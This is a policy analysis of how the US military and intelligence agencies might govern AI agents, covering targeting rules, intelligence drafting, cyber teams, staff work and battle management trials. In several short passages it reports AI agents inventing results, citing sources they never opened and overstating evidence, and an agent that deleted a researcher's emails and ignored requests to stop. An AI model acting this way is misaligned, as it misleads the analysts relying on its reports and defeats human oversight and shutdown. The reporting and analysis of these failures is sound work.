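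Just Security also notes that "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for using agents that plan and carry out operations in many steps, has no clear place in the directive. It recommends that the update give it one, but doesn't specify where it should fit. The two proposals agree that there is a gap but disagree about some of the facts. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Just Security says that the V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. If specialists can't agree on how to classify one drone, they will find it even harder to classify software used across a headquarters.

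CSIS is right that targeting software needs rules, but its broadest test would overwhelm the senior review. The directive already holds semi-autonomous weapons to its testing and design requirements but exempts them from that review. The Pentagon could explicitly add target-ranking agents to that category and reserve the senior review for software that can launch an attack without approval.

### Four ways to set the scope

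Drafters who are not revising the directive still have to decide which systems their own rules cover. They can define the scope by weapon, function, consequence or degree of autonomy, and the choice can determine whether the rules cover a particular agent.

Suppose an unarmed drone is watching a bridge for an army brigade. An agent detects a truck that looks like a rocket launcher, turns the drone's camera to follow it, and moves it from ninth to second on the target list. An officer still has to approve any strike.

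| Rules apply to | Turning the camera | Updating the target list |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Not covered, because the drone is unarmed | Not covered, unless the list is part of a weapon system |
| Functions that support targeting | Covered if the purpose is to find or confirm targets | Covered |
| Actions that could cause death or serious harm | Covered if troops rely on the watch over the bridge | Covered |
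| Agents that act without approval | Covered | Covered only if nobody has to confirm the change |

A rule about weapons is the easiest to apply, because the Pentagon already has procedures for them. But whether the rule covers an agent that turns a drone's camera depends on what the drone is carrying. If a brigade adds a missile, turning the camera becomes part of how an armed system finds its target, even though the agent itself has not changed.

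*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill defines the AI systems it covers by what they do. The draft would have the Pentagon write guidelines for systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. It names planning, target development and the choice of weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said planning has traditionally involved many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but expected it to be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

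The draft covers systems "intended" for these purposes, so it might miss an agent that a sergeant builds for paperwork and a colleague later uses to help plan an attack. A rule that covered systems "intended or used" for these purposes would include that agent.

The civilian rules in M-25-21 identify "high-impact" AI by its consequences. This approach has the advantage of covering harm unrelated to targeting, such as an enemy column crossing the bridge while the camera is following the truck. But someone has to predict the consequences, and that is often the unit that wants the agent. Almost anything an army does could also eventually contribute to a death, so the rule needs a cut-off. It could perhaps cover only agents whose output someone will act on without redoing the work.

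A rule based on degree of autonomy would cover the camera but not the list if an officer confirms each change to the list with a click, even though a mistake in the list is more likely to get the wrong people killed. It would also cover an agent that files travel claims without asking for approval. Autonomy is more useful for deciding how much supervision an agent needs once another test has shown that the agent matters.

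The most workable rule would probably define systems by what they do and list specific actions, such as moving a sensor, changing a target list or sending an order to a weapon. The likely consequences of each action would determine how much testing it needs, and the agent's autonomy would determine where a person has to approve. In the example, the agent could move the camera freely within set limits, as long as something else was watching the bridge. It would have to show its evidence and wait for an officer's approval before changing the target list. Any order to a weapon would come under Directive 3000.09.

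A rule based on listed actions takes more work to apply than a rule about weapons, because units have to break each agent's job into actions before using the agent. But an agent that takes none of the listed actions needs no further analysis, which should clear most of the office agents on GenAI.mil.

### Allied formulas and the UN talks

Forces that fight together may share agents and target lists while working under different rules. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance, so British forces could also comply without approving every strike. The British wording is slightly firmer because it requires people to be involved, while the American standard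 requires a design that allows them to exercise judgment. Britain's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, so it would also apply to agents that are not weapons.

Australia described a "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Under this system, people apply controls at successive stages, including design, testing, training and the planning of an attack, rather than relying on a single approval. This suits AI agents well because their mistakes can begin at any stage. However, the people at each stage may assume that someone at another stage will catch the problem.

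China has proposed a much narrower category. Its 2022 paper for the same talks listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the category.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. A growing number of countries and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a 2026 target for a binding agreement, but governments missed it, partly because they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security.

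In 2023 the treaty's members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

Drafters should not wait for the talks to produce a text, because governments have been discussing the subject for more than a decade, while Trump's order requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. The negotiators are also writing rules for weapons, so they may leave each country to decide how to govern an agent that only ranks targets.

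## Dividing intelligence analysis between analysts and agents

A rule that requires an officer's approval only when an agent moves a sensor, changes a target list or sends an order to a weapon would let an agent draft intelligence reports without approval. Yet a commander may bomb a building, or leave it alone, because of a sentence the agent wrote. Rules for analysis therefore have to cover how reports are written, including which work analysts and agents each do and what analysts must still check.

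### What the agencies plan to hand over

The CIA's public position on agents has changed quickly. In June 2025 its chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, said that agents could help with the help desk and with filling in forms, "always with a human at the crucial step", according to FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025). She did not link them to espionage or analysis. Even for office work, she worried that an agent's performance might drift as its data changed, that nobody could fully explain its answers, and that the agency would need to confirm it could legally use every database the agent searched.

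Ten months later the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans to put AI "coworkers" into the software that analysts use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools will help draft key judgments (a report's main conclusions), edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Government Executive (2026) reported that people would still be part of the process.

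The first AI-generated report is hard to assess because Defense One does not describe its subject, its length or how much officers rewrote. It could have been a summary of one source or a full assessment. Ellis also promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is somewhat at odds with the plan, because key judgments state the conclusions of a report, and an analyst who edits a drafted judgment starts from the agent's answer.

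The REASON programme at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, set out to build tools that point analysts to evidence they have overlooked and help them see which explanation has the strongest support. According to IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis*, the tools would not perform the analysis or write the report.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and mentioned nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He also said that good intelligence needs good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow, which is consistent with almost any division of work between analysts and agents. The National Security Agency is also reorganising, adding a centre for AI to its mission centres, and expects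 to finish in January 2027, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, has come closer to setting a rule. Jay Harless, its director of human development, said the agency was deciding what to automate, what to augment and what to keep "purely human", according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top challenges*. DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026) reports that final assessments and decisions will never go to AI. Harless was speaking at a conference on personnel systems, so he may have meant assessments of staff as well as of foreign armies.

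Neither account lists the tasks in each category. The middle category, "augmented", will cause the most trouble because it could describe both an analyst who uses AI to translate a newspaper and one who signs a judgment that an agent drafted. Anyone who borrows NGA's categories to write rules should apply them to each step of producing a report.

### The standards a draft already has to meet

American analysts already work to common standards. Congress required them in a 2004 law that drew on the findings of the September 11 commission (McMahon, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended them since.

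Under the nine tradecraft standards, analysts must describe their sources and how credible they are, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternatives. They must also address the reader's needs, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier reports, judge accurately, and use visual material where it helps. Words of likelihood stand for fixed ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Analysts may also state a level of confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgment is, but they must put it in a separate sentence from the likelihood.

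These standards cover every analytic product, including an agent's draft, but they depend on the author holding a view. An analyst who writes "likely" is reporting an estimate that a colleague can question, whereas an agent may write it because similar reports usually do, and the reader cannot tell which is the case.

Software can check some of the standards from the text alone. For example, it can confirm that the words of likelihood come from the approved list and that sources have the numbered endnotes required by ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. But the checker needs the underlying material and some knowledge of the source to find out whether the author ignored an inconvenient report or whether a source had a reason to lie. An AI coworker that compares only the draft with the standards could therefore pass a well-formed report that is wrong.

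ODNI has begun to adapt its rules with a newer standard on open-source intelligence (intelligence from public or commercially available information), which explains how to cite AI-generated reports and services, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. The standard is unclassified and replaces a 2017 document that was not public, so companies and universities can now use it too, Federal News Network reports. Citations work well for AI output used as a source, but an endnote is the wrong place to record that an agent wrote the paragraph itself. Agencies probably need a separate label showing which passages the agent drafted.

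### From the question to the briefing

Intelligence agencies disclose little about their own agents, so much of the evidence on what agents can do comes from commercial systems and academic research. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, which cover collection and analysis thoroughly but verification, reporting and decision support much less.

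| Step | What agents can do now | Announced plans | What a person must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Turn a question into a search plan | None specific | Whether this is the question the reader needs answered |
| Search | Query many databases and websites in one run | CIA: make its own data easier to find | Which sources the agent could not reach or never opened |
| Triage | Sort and summarise large volumes of material | CIA: sort material and flag trends | A sample of what the agent discarded |
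| Source evaluation | Find relevant sources, but often overstate them | None specific | How the source knows, and why it might mislead |
| Hypotheses | Suggest alternatives and missing evidence | IARPA: tools to compare explanations | Whether another explanation fits the same evidence |
| Judgment | Offer a conclusion, often too firmly | CIA: draft key judgments; NGA: keep final assessments human | Whether the analyst would defend the stated probability |
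| Drafting | Write a full report with citations | CIA: draft and edit | Whether any claim goes further than its sources |
| Review | Check wording and format | CIA: compare drafts with tradecraft standards | The reasoning, by someone who did not task the agent |
| Briefing | Summarise a finished report | None specific | Whether the briefer can answer questions without the agent |

The wording of a question can lead an agent into mistakes. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) noticed that agents overstated their conclusions more when asked which of two options was more promising. The question presupposed a choice, and the agents dropped important qualifications to justify one. An analyst who asks an agent which of two generals will seize power risks the same mistake, since perhaps neither will.

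Errors in triage are the hardest to find because the report doesn't show what was discarded. ODNI's standards call for analysis based on all available relevant information. If an agent reduces 5,000 messages to 40, someone has to check a sample of the other 4,960 for relevant ones, and the system has to keep the messages until that check is done.

Source evaluation is harder for intelligence agencies than for most users of research agents, because some of their sources are trying to deceive them. An enemy who knows that an agency uses agents to sift public material can plant stories for the agents to find. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only under benign conditions, and Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation. Agencies also cannot rely on published scores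 to judge how well an agent evaluates sources, because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

Test results also depend heavily on the form of the test. Palmieri and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. When other researchers had models sort raw material, search further and write reports, as threat analysts do, none did the harder parts to a standard that analysts would accept.

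Palmieri and colleagues would let AI help with collection and triage for now, and leave verification, reporting and decision support to analysts. The CIA's plan also puts AI into drafting and review, the steps with the least published evidence, though the agency may have better evidence of its own. The plan has precedents. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from a Washington think tank that promotes AI in national security, urged managers to break the analytic process into its elements and automate some of them. It singled out review as a step with a great deal of human redundancy.

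Review is partly meant to be redundant, because a second reader catches what the first one missed. An agent could be a cheap extra reader, but it would be a poor replacement for the last human one, especially if the same model wrote the draft, since it is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

### One report with twelve sources

Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether a hostile state will move rocket launchers to a disputed border within a month. The agent drafts two pages, cites twelve sources and concludes that the move is "very likely". The analyst has twenty minutes, so she checks three citations at random. Each link opens, each source is about the launchers and each figure matches, so she approves the report.

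If two of the twelve citations do not support the claims attached to them, an analyst who checks three at random will miss both about 55% of the time. If only one is bad, she will miss it 75% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of two bad citations, she would have to check eight.

Checking all twelve would still miss other faults:

- Five of the sources are news stories that repeat one minister's threat. The report has twelve citations but only eight independent sources.
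- One source shows mechanics servicing the launchers and another reports that soldiers have lost their leave. The agent combined these with the threat and inferred preparations for a move. Each citation is accurate, but no source supports the combination.
- The agent also found a report that the launchers have no ammunition, and left it out.

Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of overstatement "smoothing", in which an agent turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions and had an AI judge score each conclusion against all the documents cited in the system's report. Google's Gemini Deep Research did worst, materially overstating 85 to 93% of its conclusions. The best two systems, OpenAI's Luna and Sol, overstated 22 to 32%. These rates may be somewhat high, because a human annotator who scored a sample agreed with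 only 62% of the judge's flags.

One cause was that agents rarely read what they cited. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both wrote about two-thirds of their reports without opening any cited page, relying mostly on the short extracts that a search engine returns. At Luna's rate, the agent in the example would have opened about two of its twelve sources.

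The sources an agent cites often don't support its claims, even when the links work and the pages are relevant. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of which their makers have since replaced. Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but only 39 to 77% of citations supported the facts attached to them. Accuracy fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's fell from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. An analyst who tells an agent to keep searching may therefore get a less accurate report.

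The scoring was strict, because a citation failed not only if the source contradicted the fact but also if the fact was absent or uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports another test, in which citation accuracy was 78 to 94%, depending on the system. Fewer figures exist for intelligence work. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. It found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. An agency should measure its own agent on its own material before deciding how much checking is enough.

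Singha Roy and colleagues got two agents to overstate less often by giving them the full text of the documents they cited and telling them to match their conclusions to the evidence. Luna's rate fell from 29% to 12% and Sonnet 5's from 61% to 25%. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect. Rules could therefore require an agent to open every source it cites and keep a log showing that it did.

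Logs also help reviewers catch analysis that was never done. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers could use the logs to compare what the agents reported with what they had computed.

The analyst could then spend her twenty minutes on the main judgment, reading everything that bears on it, including documents the agent retrieved but did not cite, and counting the independent sources. Before she starts, a second agent could search for contrary evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues built such an agent as part of their scoring system. When they gave Sonnet 5 the evidence the system had collected for and against the model's conclusions, its revised reports gained 12 points on an expert-written scoring guide, from a starting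 score of 64. Revising without that evidence added only about one point. If twenty minutes is still too short, the honest course is to send the report out with a label saying that nobody has checked it fully.

### Signs that review has become a formality

A review step can remain on paper long after people have stopped doing it properly. Busy reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a fluent report with working links encourages it. Managers could look for these signs:

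- Approval takes the same few minutes whether a report cites three sources or thirty.
- Reviewers correct the wording but almost never change a likelihood or send a draft back.
- Access records show that the reviewer opened none of the sources.
- The analyst cannot explain the judgment without asking the agent again.
- Errors that a manager has planted on purpose reach the final version.

Planted errors give the best evidence of how closely reviewers check an agent's drafts. Few rejections might mean only that the agent writes good drafts, but a reviewer who misses a planted error did not check closely enough. Managers must remove the planted errors before a report goes out.

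ODNI's standards already require each agency to evaluate its reports regularly and send an annual account to ODNI. Agencies could use the same programme to compare reports drafted by agents with reports written by people. Evaluators should not know which are which, so their copies would have to omit the label. This comparison will become more important if officers come to manage teams of agents, as Ellis expects, because each officer will have more drafts to approve.

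### What studies of working analysts show

The clearest controlled result comes from computer security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts with and without help from a Microsoft agent as they sorted emails that users had reported as possible fraud. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The task suits an agent unusually well because the emails are numerous and similar and each has a right answer, whereas a question about a foreign leader's intentions may not be settled for years, if ever.

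Analysts do not always want AI to give them a verdict. In a ten-month trial at the security firm eSentire, 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025). That is fewer than two questions per analyst per week. Only 4% of the requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, SecurityBrief UK reports. The researchers took this as a sign that the model supported analysts' own decisions. But the trial had no comparison group and used an old model. Analysts may ask for more verdicts as they come to trust newer models.

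Financial analysts resemble intelligence analysts more closely, because they also gather scattered information and make forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines how financial analysts' reports changed after some of them gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet. The reports changed little during 2023. In the first quarter of 2024, they used about two more text sources and covered nearly three more topics about each company than the comparison group's reports. A reviewer who counts sources would rate them more highly, but wider coverage does not by itself make a forecast better.

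*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that professionals still wrote better investment reports than research agents. Analysts at one firm scored 3.73 out of 4 for depth. The agents' reports were generally "fair", or about 2, although some agents matched or beat the professionals in stating their assumptions.

*SmartBook* (2023) is the study closest to military intelligence, but it is among the smallest. Ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports evaluated AI-drafted situation reports. A group this size can identify useful features and obvious faults, but it is too small to establish how often a drafted judgment would mislead a commander.

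None of these studies checks intelligence assessments written with and without an agent against what later happened. An agency could run that trial itself by picking questions that events will settle within a few months, assigning them at random to analysts with and without agents, and scoring the analysts' probabilities against the outcomes. It should also record how long the work took, since an agent that saves hours without reducing accuracy would be worth having.

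### Which jobs and skills are at risk

The argument over whether agents will displace analysts combines several claims that need different evidence. The claim that tasks will disappear is the easiest to support. Ellis's plan would use software for part of the drafting, editing and checking that analysts now do.

There is no good public evidence that *posts* have disappeared because of AI. NGA lost staff in 2025, but that followed the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, discussed the cuts' effect on his staff in March of that year (Petersen, *NGA's Frank Whitworth on Workforce Reduction, AI Deployment*, 2025). By June 2026 NGA was hiring again and had about 14,500 civilian, military and contract workers (Defense One, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026). The number who left is not public, and employment figures for the largest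 intelligence agencies are classified, so outsiders would struggle to detect any AI-related losses.

Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior NGA official, said that every new employee must show some ability with AI and data management, and that existing staff must take training in both. Baker uses an agent at work and hopes it will eventually help train him.

Sasha Muth, Harless's deputy, spoke of "a lot of fear" among NGA staff about losing their jobs, and said that part of her task was to persuade them that AI would help them rather than replace them. Harless has promised that some work will always be human, but that does not guarantee how many people will be employed to do it. If agents halve the time an analyst needs for a report, an agency can produce twice as many reports or employ half as many analysts. Congress and the agency's leaders will make that choice through budgets.

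There is some evidence that demand for analysis will grow. NGA receives more data than its analysts can process, and Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology. But agents might absorb the extra work, because only some of the processing needed to clear a backlog of unread images requires a person.

The most serious risk may be to entry-level training. Muth's biggest fear is that NGA will lose much of its expertise within five years because it has automated the work through which people learned their trade. The agency is already reconsidering what qualifications it needs for entry-level jobs. Junior analysts learn to judge sources by searching, sorting and drafting, and those are the first tasks that agencies are giving to agents. Dover argues that the analyst's job is increasingly to find the machine's mistakes. That takes experience, so an agency could keep every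 senior analyst it has today and still have few people able to check an agent's work in ten years.

A broader objection, also from within the American intelligence community, is that generative AI changes how analysts think. On this view, a model that suggests how to frame a problem influences the answer before anyone weighs the evidence. Its confident prose makes weak hypotheses look strong, and analysts who use the same model drift towards the same mainstream interpretation. Junior staff also spend less time arguing with mentors. Proposed remedies include labelling what AI contributed, using several models, and keeping formal dissent and devil's advocacy.

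Much of this argument is plausible, and agents' tendency to overstate mixed evidence supports part of it. It is weaker where it relies on the claim that AI cannot reason or produce new knowledge. One reason given for that claim is that chatbots describe themselves this way, but such descriptions mostly reflect training. In results from 2026, 61% of Luna's conclusions showed no overstatement when it had the full documents and instructions to weigh them carefully. This is evidence against the claim, because weighing conflicting evidence and limiting a conclusion to fit it is a large part of reasoning under the tradecraft standards.

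As agents improve, analysts have less reason to check the agents' work, so they get less practice and may miss the mistakes that remain. NGA planned training and certification to teach everyone who builds or uses its AI how to use the tools, but agencies also need to preserve the ability to work without them. They could have junior analysts write down their own judgment and probability before opening the agent's draft, which would also give a reviewer something to compare with the agent's answer. They could also have junior analysts produce some reports each year without an agent.

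## Dividing cyber, planning and staff work between people and agents

An analyst can correct a mistake in a draft before anyone acts on it, but cyber operators, planners and staff officers often can't, because their work is itself an action or an order. If an agent wrongly blocks part of a military network, the units there lose their connection at once, and reversing the change an hour later doesn't make up for the time they were cut off. Rules for this work have to specify which actions an agent may take before a person reviews them.

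### A cyber team made of agents

Army Cyber Command runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten civilians and service members who work only on AI. In about 45 days, the group built and trained agents that copied human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Each agent has a job taken from the human cyber force. The early agents included developers, data engineers, host analysts (who examine individual computers for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analysts (who look for ways into a system).

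*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. These teams hunt for intruders and defend networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the agents train, then work in an isolated test network, and move onto the Army's part of the Pentagon's network "over time", so mapping out a full team does not mean that one is already defending the Army.

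In August, the agents already in daily use were 17 "agentic mission elements", which search that network, and a red team, which attacks the Army's own systems to find weaknesses. The task force also helps staff with simpler jobs such as writing situation reports.

Eubank said people keep responsibility for all the risk. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, and until then all work is "human-in-the-loop", according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The arrangement Eubank described may be looser. The agent teams checked in with a human team daily, and in August he spoke of people "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). A daily check-in is not approval of each action, though it may be enough for an agent that only searches.

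Each agent also has a job qualification record, as a soldier would. When it makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains. This system is easy for supervisors to understand because they already know what each job involves. But a qualification is only reliable if whoever passes the hard tests can also do the easy ones, which isn't true of AI models. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent therefore needs to be tested on every task in its role, and again after retraining.

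Eubank said work that had taken an analytics support officer six months could take an agent two days. Ceder does not describe the work or how anyone checked it, so the comparison shows little except that the command is enthusiastic about agents. Eubank also said none of the agents had "strayed", and that the command reduces its guardrails in steps as the agents learn. This is reasonable if each step depends on evidence, but the board's criteria are not public.

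Two further projects would give agents more freedom. Project Griffin is a pilot for agents that defend Army networks by themselves, for example by changing firewalls and patching vulnerabilities. The requirements include an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). By October the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two. The project puts a human *on* the loop because attackers with AI may move faster than analysts can. A kill switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and the agent obeys. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an agent that rapidly deleted emails from the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta and ignored requests to stop. Attackers could also target the agents. DefenseScoop reports that an Army official told companies that vulnerable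 agents would leave the network more exposed than before.

The other project, ECHOTRIBBLE, is mainly for attack. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents in which Army Cyber Command asks potential contractors for agents that find their own way through an adversary's network and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called this "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked computers that nobody meant them to attack. The programme is at an early stage. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so its senior review would not apply, and limits on these agents will have to come from other rules.

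### Commanding agents

Nichols, a US Air Force major and cyber officer, thinks the Pentagon is wrong to treat agents as tools. He wants it to put them under commanders, as it does with troops. Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve the goal, even when they are out of contact.

His strongest point is that a commander who delegates to an agent keeps all of the responsibility. A person who is given a task becomes answerable for part of it, but an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind for a court to judge. The commander who fielded the agent is therefore responsible for everything it does, including any tasks it passes to other agents without a human having written them. Agents that share a model can also fail together, whereas one soldier's lapse does not make a thousand others fail.

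Nichols blames slow progress on this way of thinking about agents and on dependence on suppliers. Most leading models run on distant servers, so an enemy can cut the connection, and a contract dispute can end access to the model before any fighting starts. He would let units run smaller models that they control and can retrain. He would even remove a model's built-in refusals, provided officials then test the altered version.

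He proposes giving about six officers one agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would have ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. Agents would do everything else. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record model versions, orders, agents' tasks and human interventions.

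Nichols's evidence that this would work comes from the dozens of agents he runs in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware. If they fail, he loses his own money. He admits that this doesn't translate to combat, and a year of pilot programs would test the idea properly. The records and the named commander are worth having either way, and neither depends on thinking of an agent as a subordinate.

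### Why staff work is slower to change

"Action officers" are the staff who draft papers, prepare briefings and get other offices to agree. In *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, observes that they do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. He is confident that software could do much of it, but how much depends on the stage of the work.

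| Stage | What software could do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Start recurring tasks on time and ask for missing guidance | Ownership of the task |
| Assignment | Send work to the right office, using organisation charts and regulations | Tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis | Break down a problem and criticise the plan | Framing the problem first |
| Deliverable | Draft papers and tailor talking points | Judging what the organisation will accept and can fund |
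| Implementation | Collect updates and write status reports | Making sure that people follow through |

Canter illustrates this with a failed project. A senior official ordered a tool that would combine operational and intelligence reports, signed the memo days before leaving and named nobody to contact. The task went to the wrong office several times and was weeks overdue when it reached Canter. The project relied on technology that did not exist, and no standing body oversaw it. Software could have found the right office on the first day, but the project would still have failed, and the tidier paperwork might have made a bad idea look official.

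Canter sees the main obstacles as organisational. Tasks lack clear owners, offices would automate at different speeds, and nobody has written the guidance that staff need. Classified networks, which have no connection to outside systems, will also lag behind unclassified ones. Nichols's plan avoids most of these problems because each of his units has one commander. A Pentagon paper, however, may need the consent of a dozen offices, and using a better model does not resolve disagreements between them.

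Nichols and Canter also differ on how much discretion to give software. Nichols wants agents that can act on a commander's intent when nobody can reach them. Canter sees a use for software that decides when a late answer would do more harm than leaving out an office, but he would restrict it to explicit rules that people wrote, so that anyone can trace the decision. Canter's approach is the better default for staff work, since an officer in the Pentagon can usually ask a superior.

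Wartime pressure can overcome some of the inertia. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the Iran war, technical experts built dozens of prototypes while working beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The number of prototypes shows that the staff had plenty of work they wanted help with, but it doesn't show how many of the tools lasted.

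### Battle managers with and without AI

The best public data on operators comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The tools only make recommendations, and most are narrower than agents, but they take over the kind of work planning agents would do.

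In the DASH 2 experiment in July 2025, six companies and one military team wrote software to pick the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The software took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Its error rate was about the same as people's. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that to over 90%.

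In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators took on a harder task, building whole courses of action that allowed for fuel, timing, routes and risk. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. With the best tool, 97% of the options were viable, compared with 48% of those people produced.

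In May 2026, the Air Force chained together tools from different companies to identify objects, match weapons to them and produce courses of action. A captain said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors can compound when tools are chained. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the chain would be right only 73% of the time.

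The software is faster than people, but how much faster is uncertain. For DASH 2, the Air Force says it was 16 times faster. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a general's figure of roughly 400 times. An airman said the job took his crew about ten minutes by hand, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), which would make the software at least 60 times faster. These figures are probably for different parts of the job.

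More options are not always better. Two companies each produced over 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. No crew can read 300 options under pressure, so the software's ranking determines which ones they consider. If only 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable. Major General Bob Claude, who led the Air Force team behind the sprints, said that some of the machines' courses of action were viable and some were not (Blumenstein, 2025, *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*).

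The gap between 97% and 48% should be read with the most caution. The 97% is for the best of several tools, and Henley gives no average for the rest. The 48% may partly reflect unfamiliar work, since DASH 2 included ships, space systems and cyber capabilities, and one sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A "viable" output may also still need work. A lieutenant in DASH 3 described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

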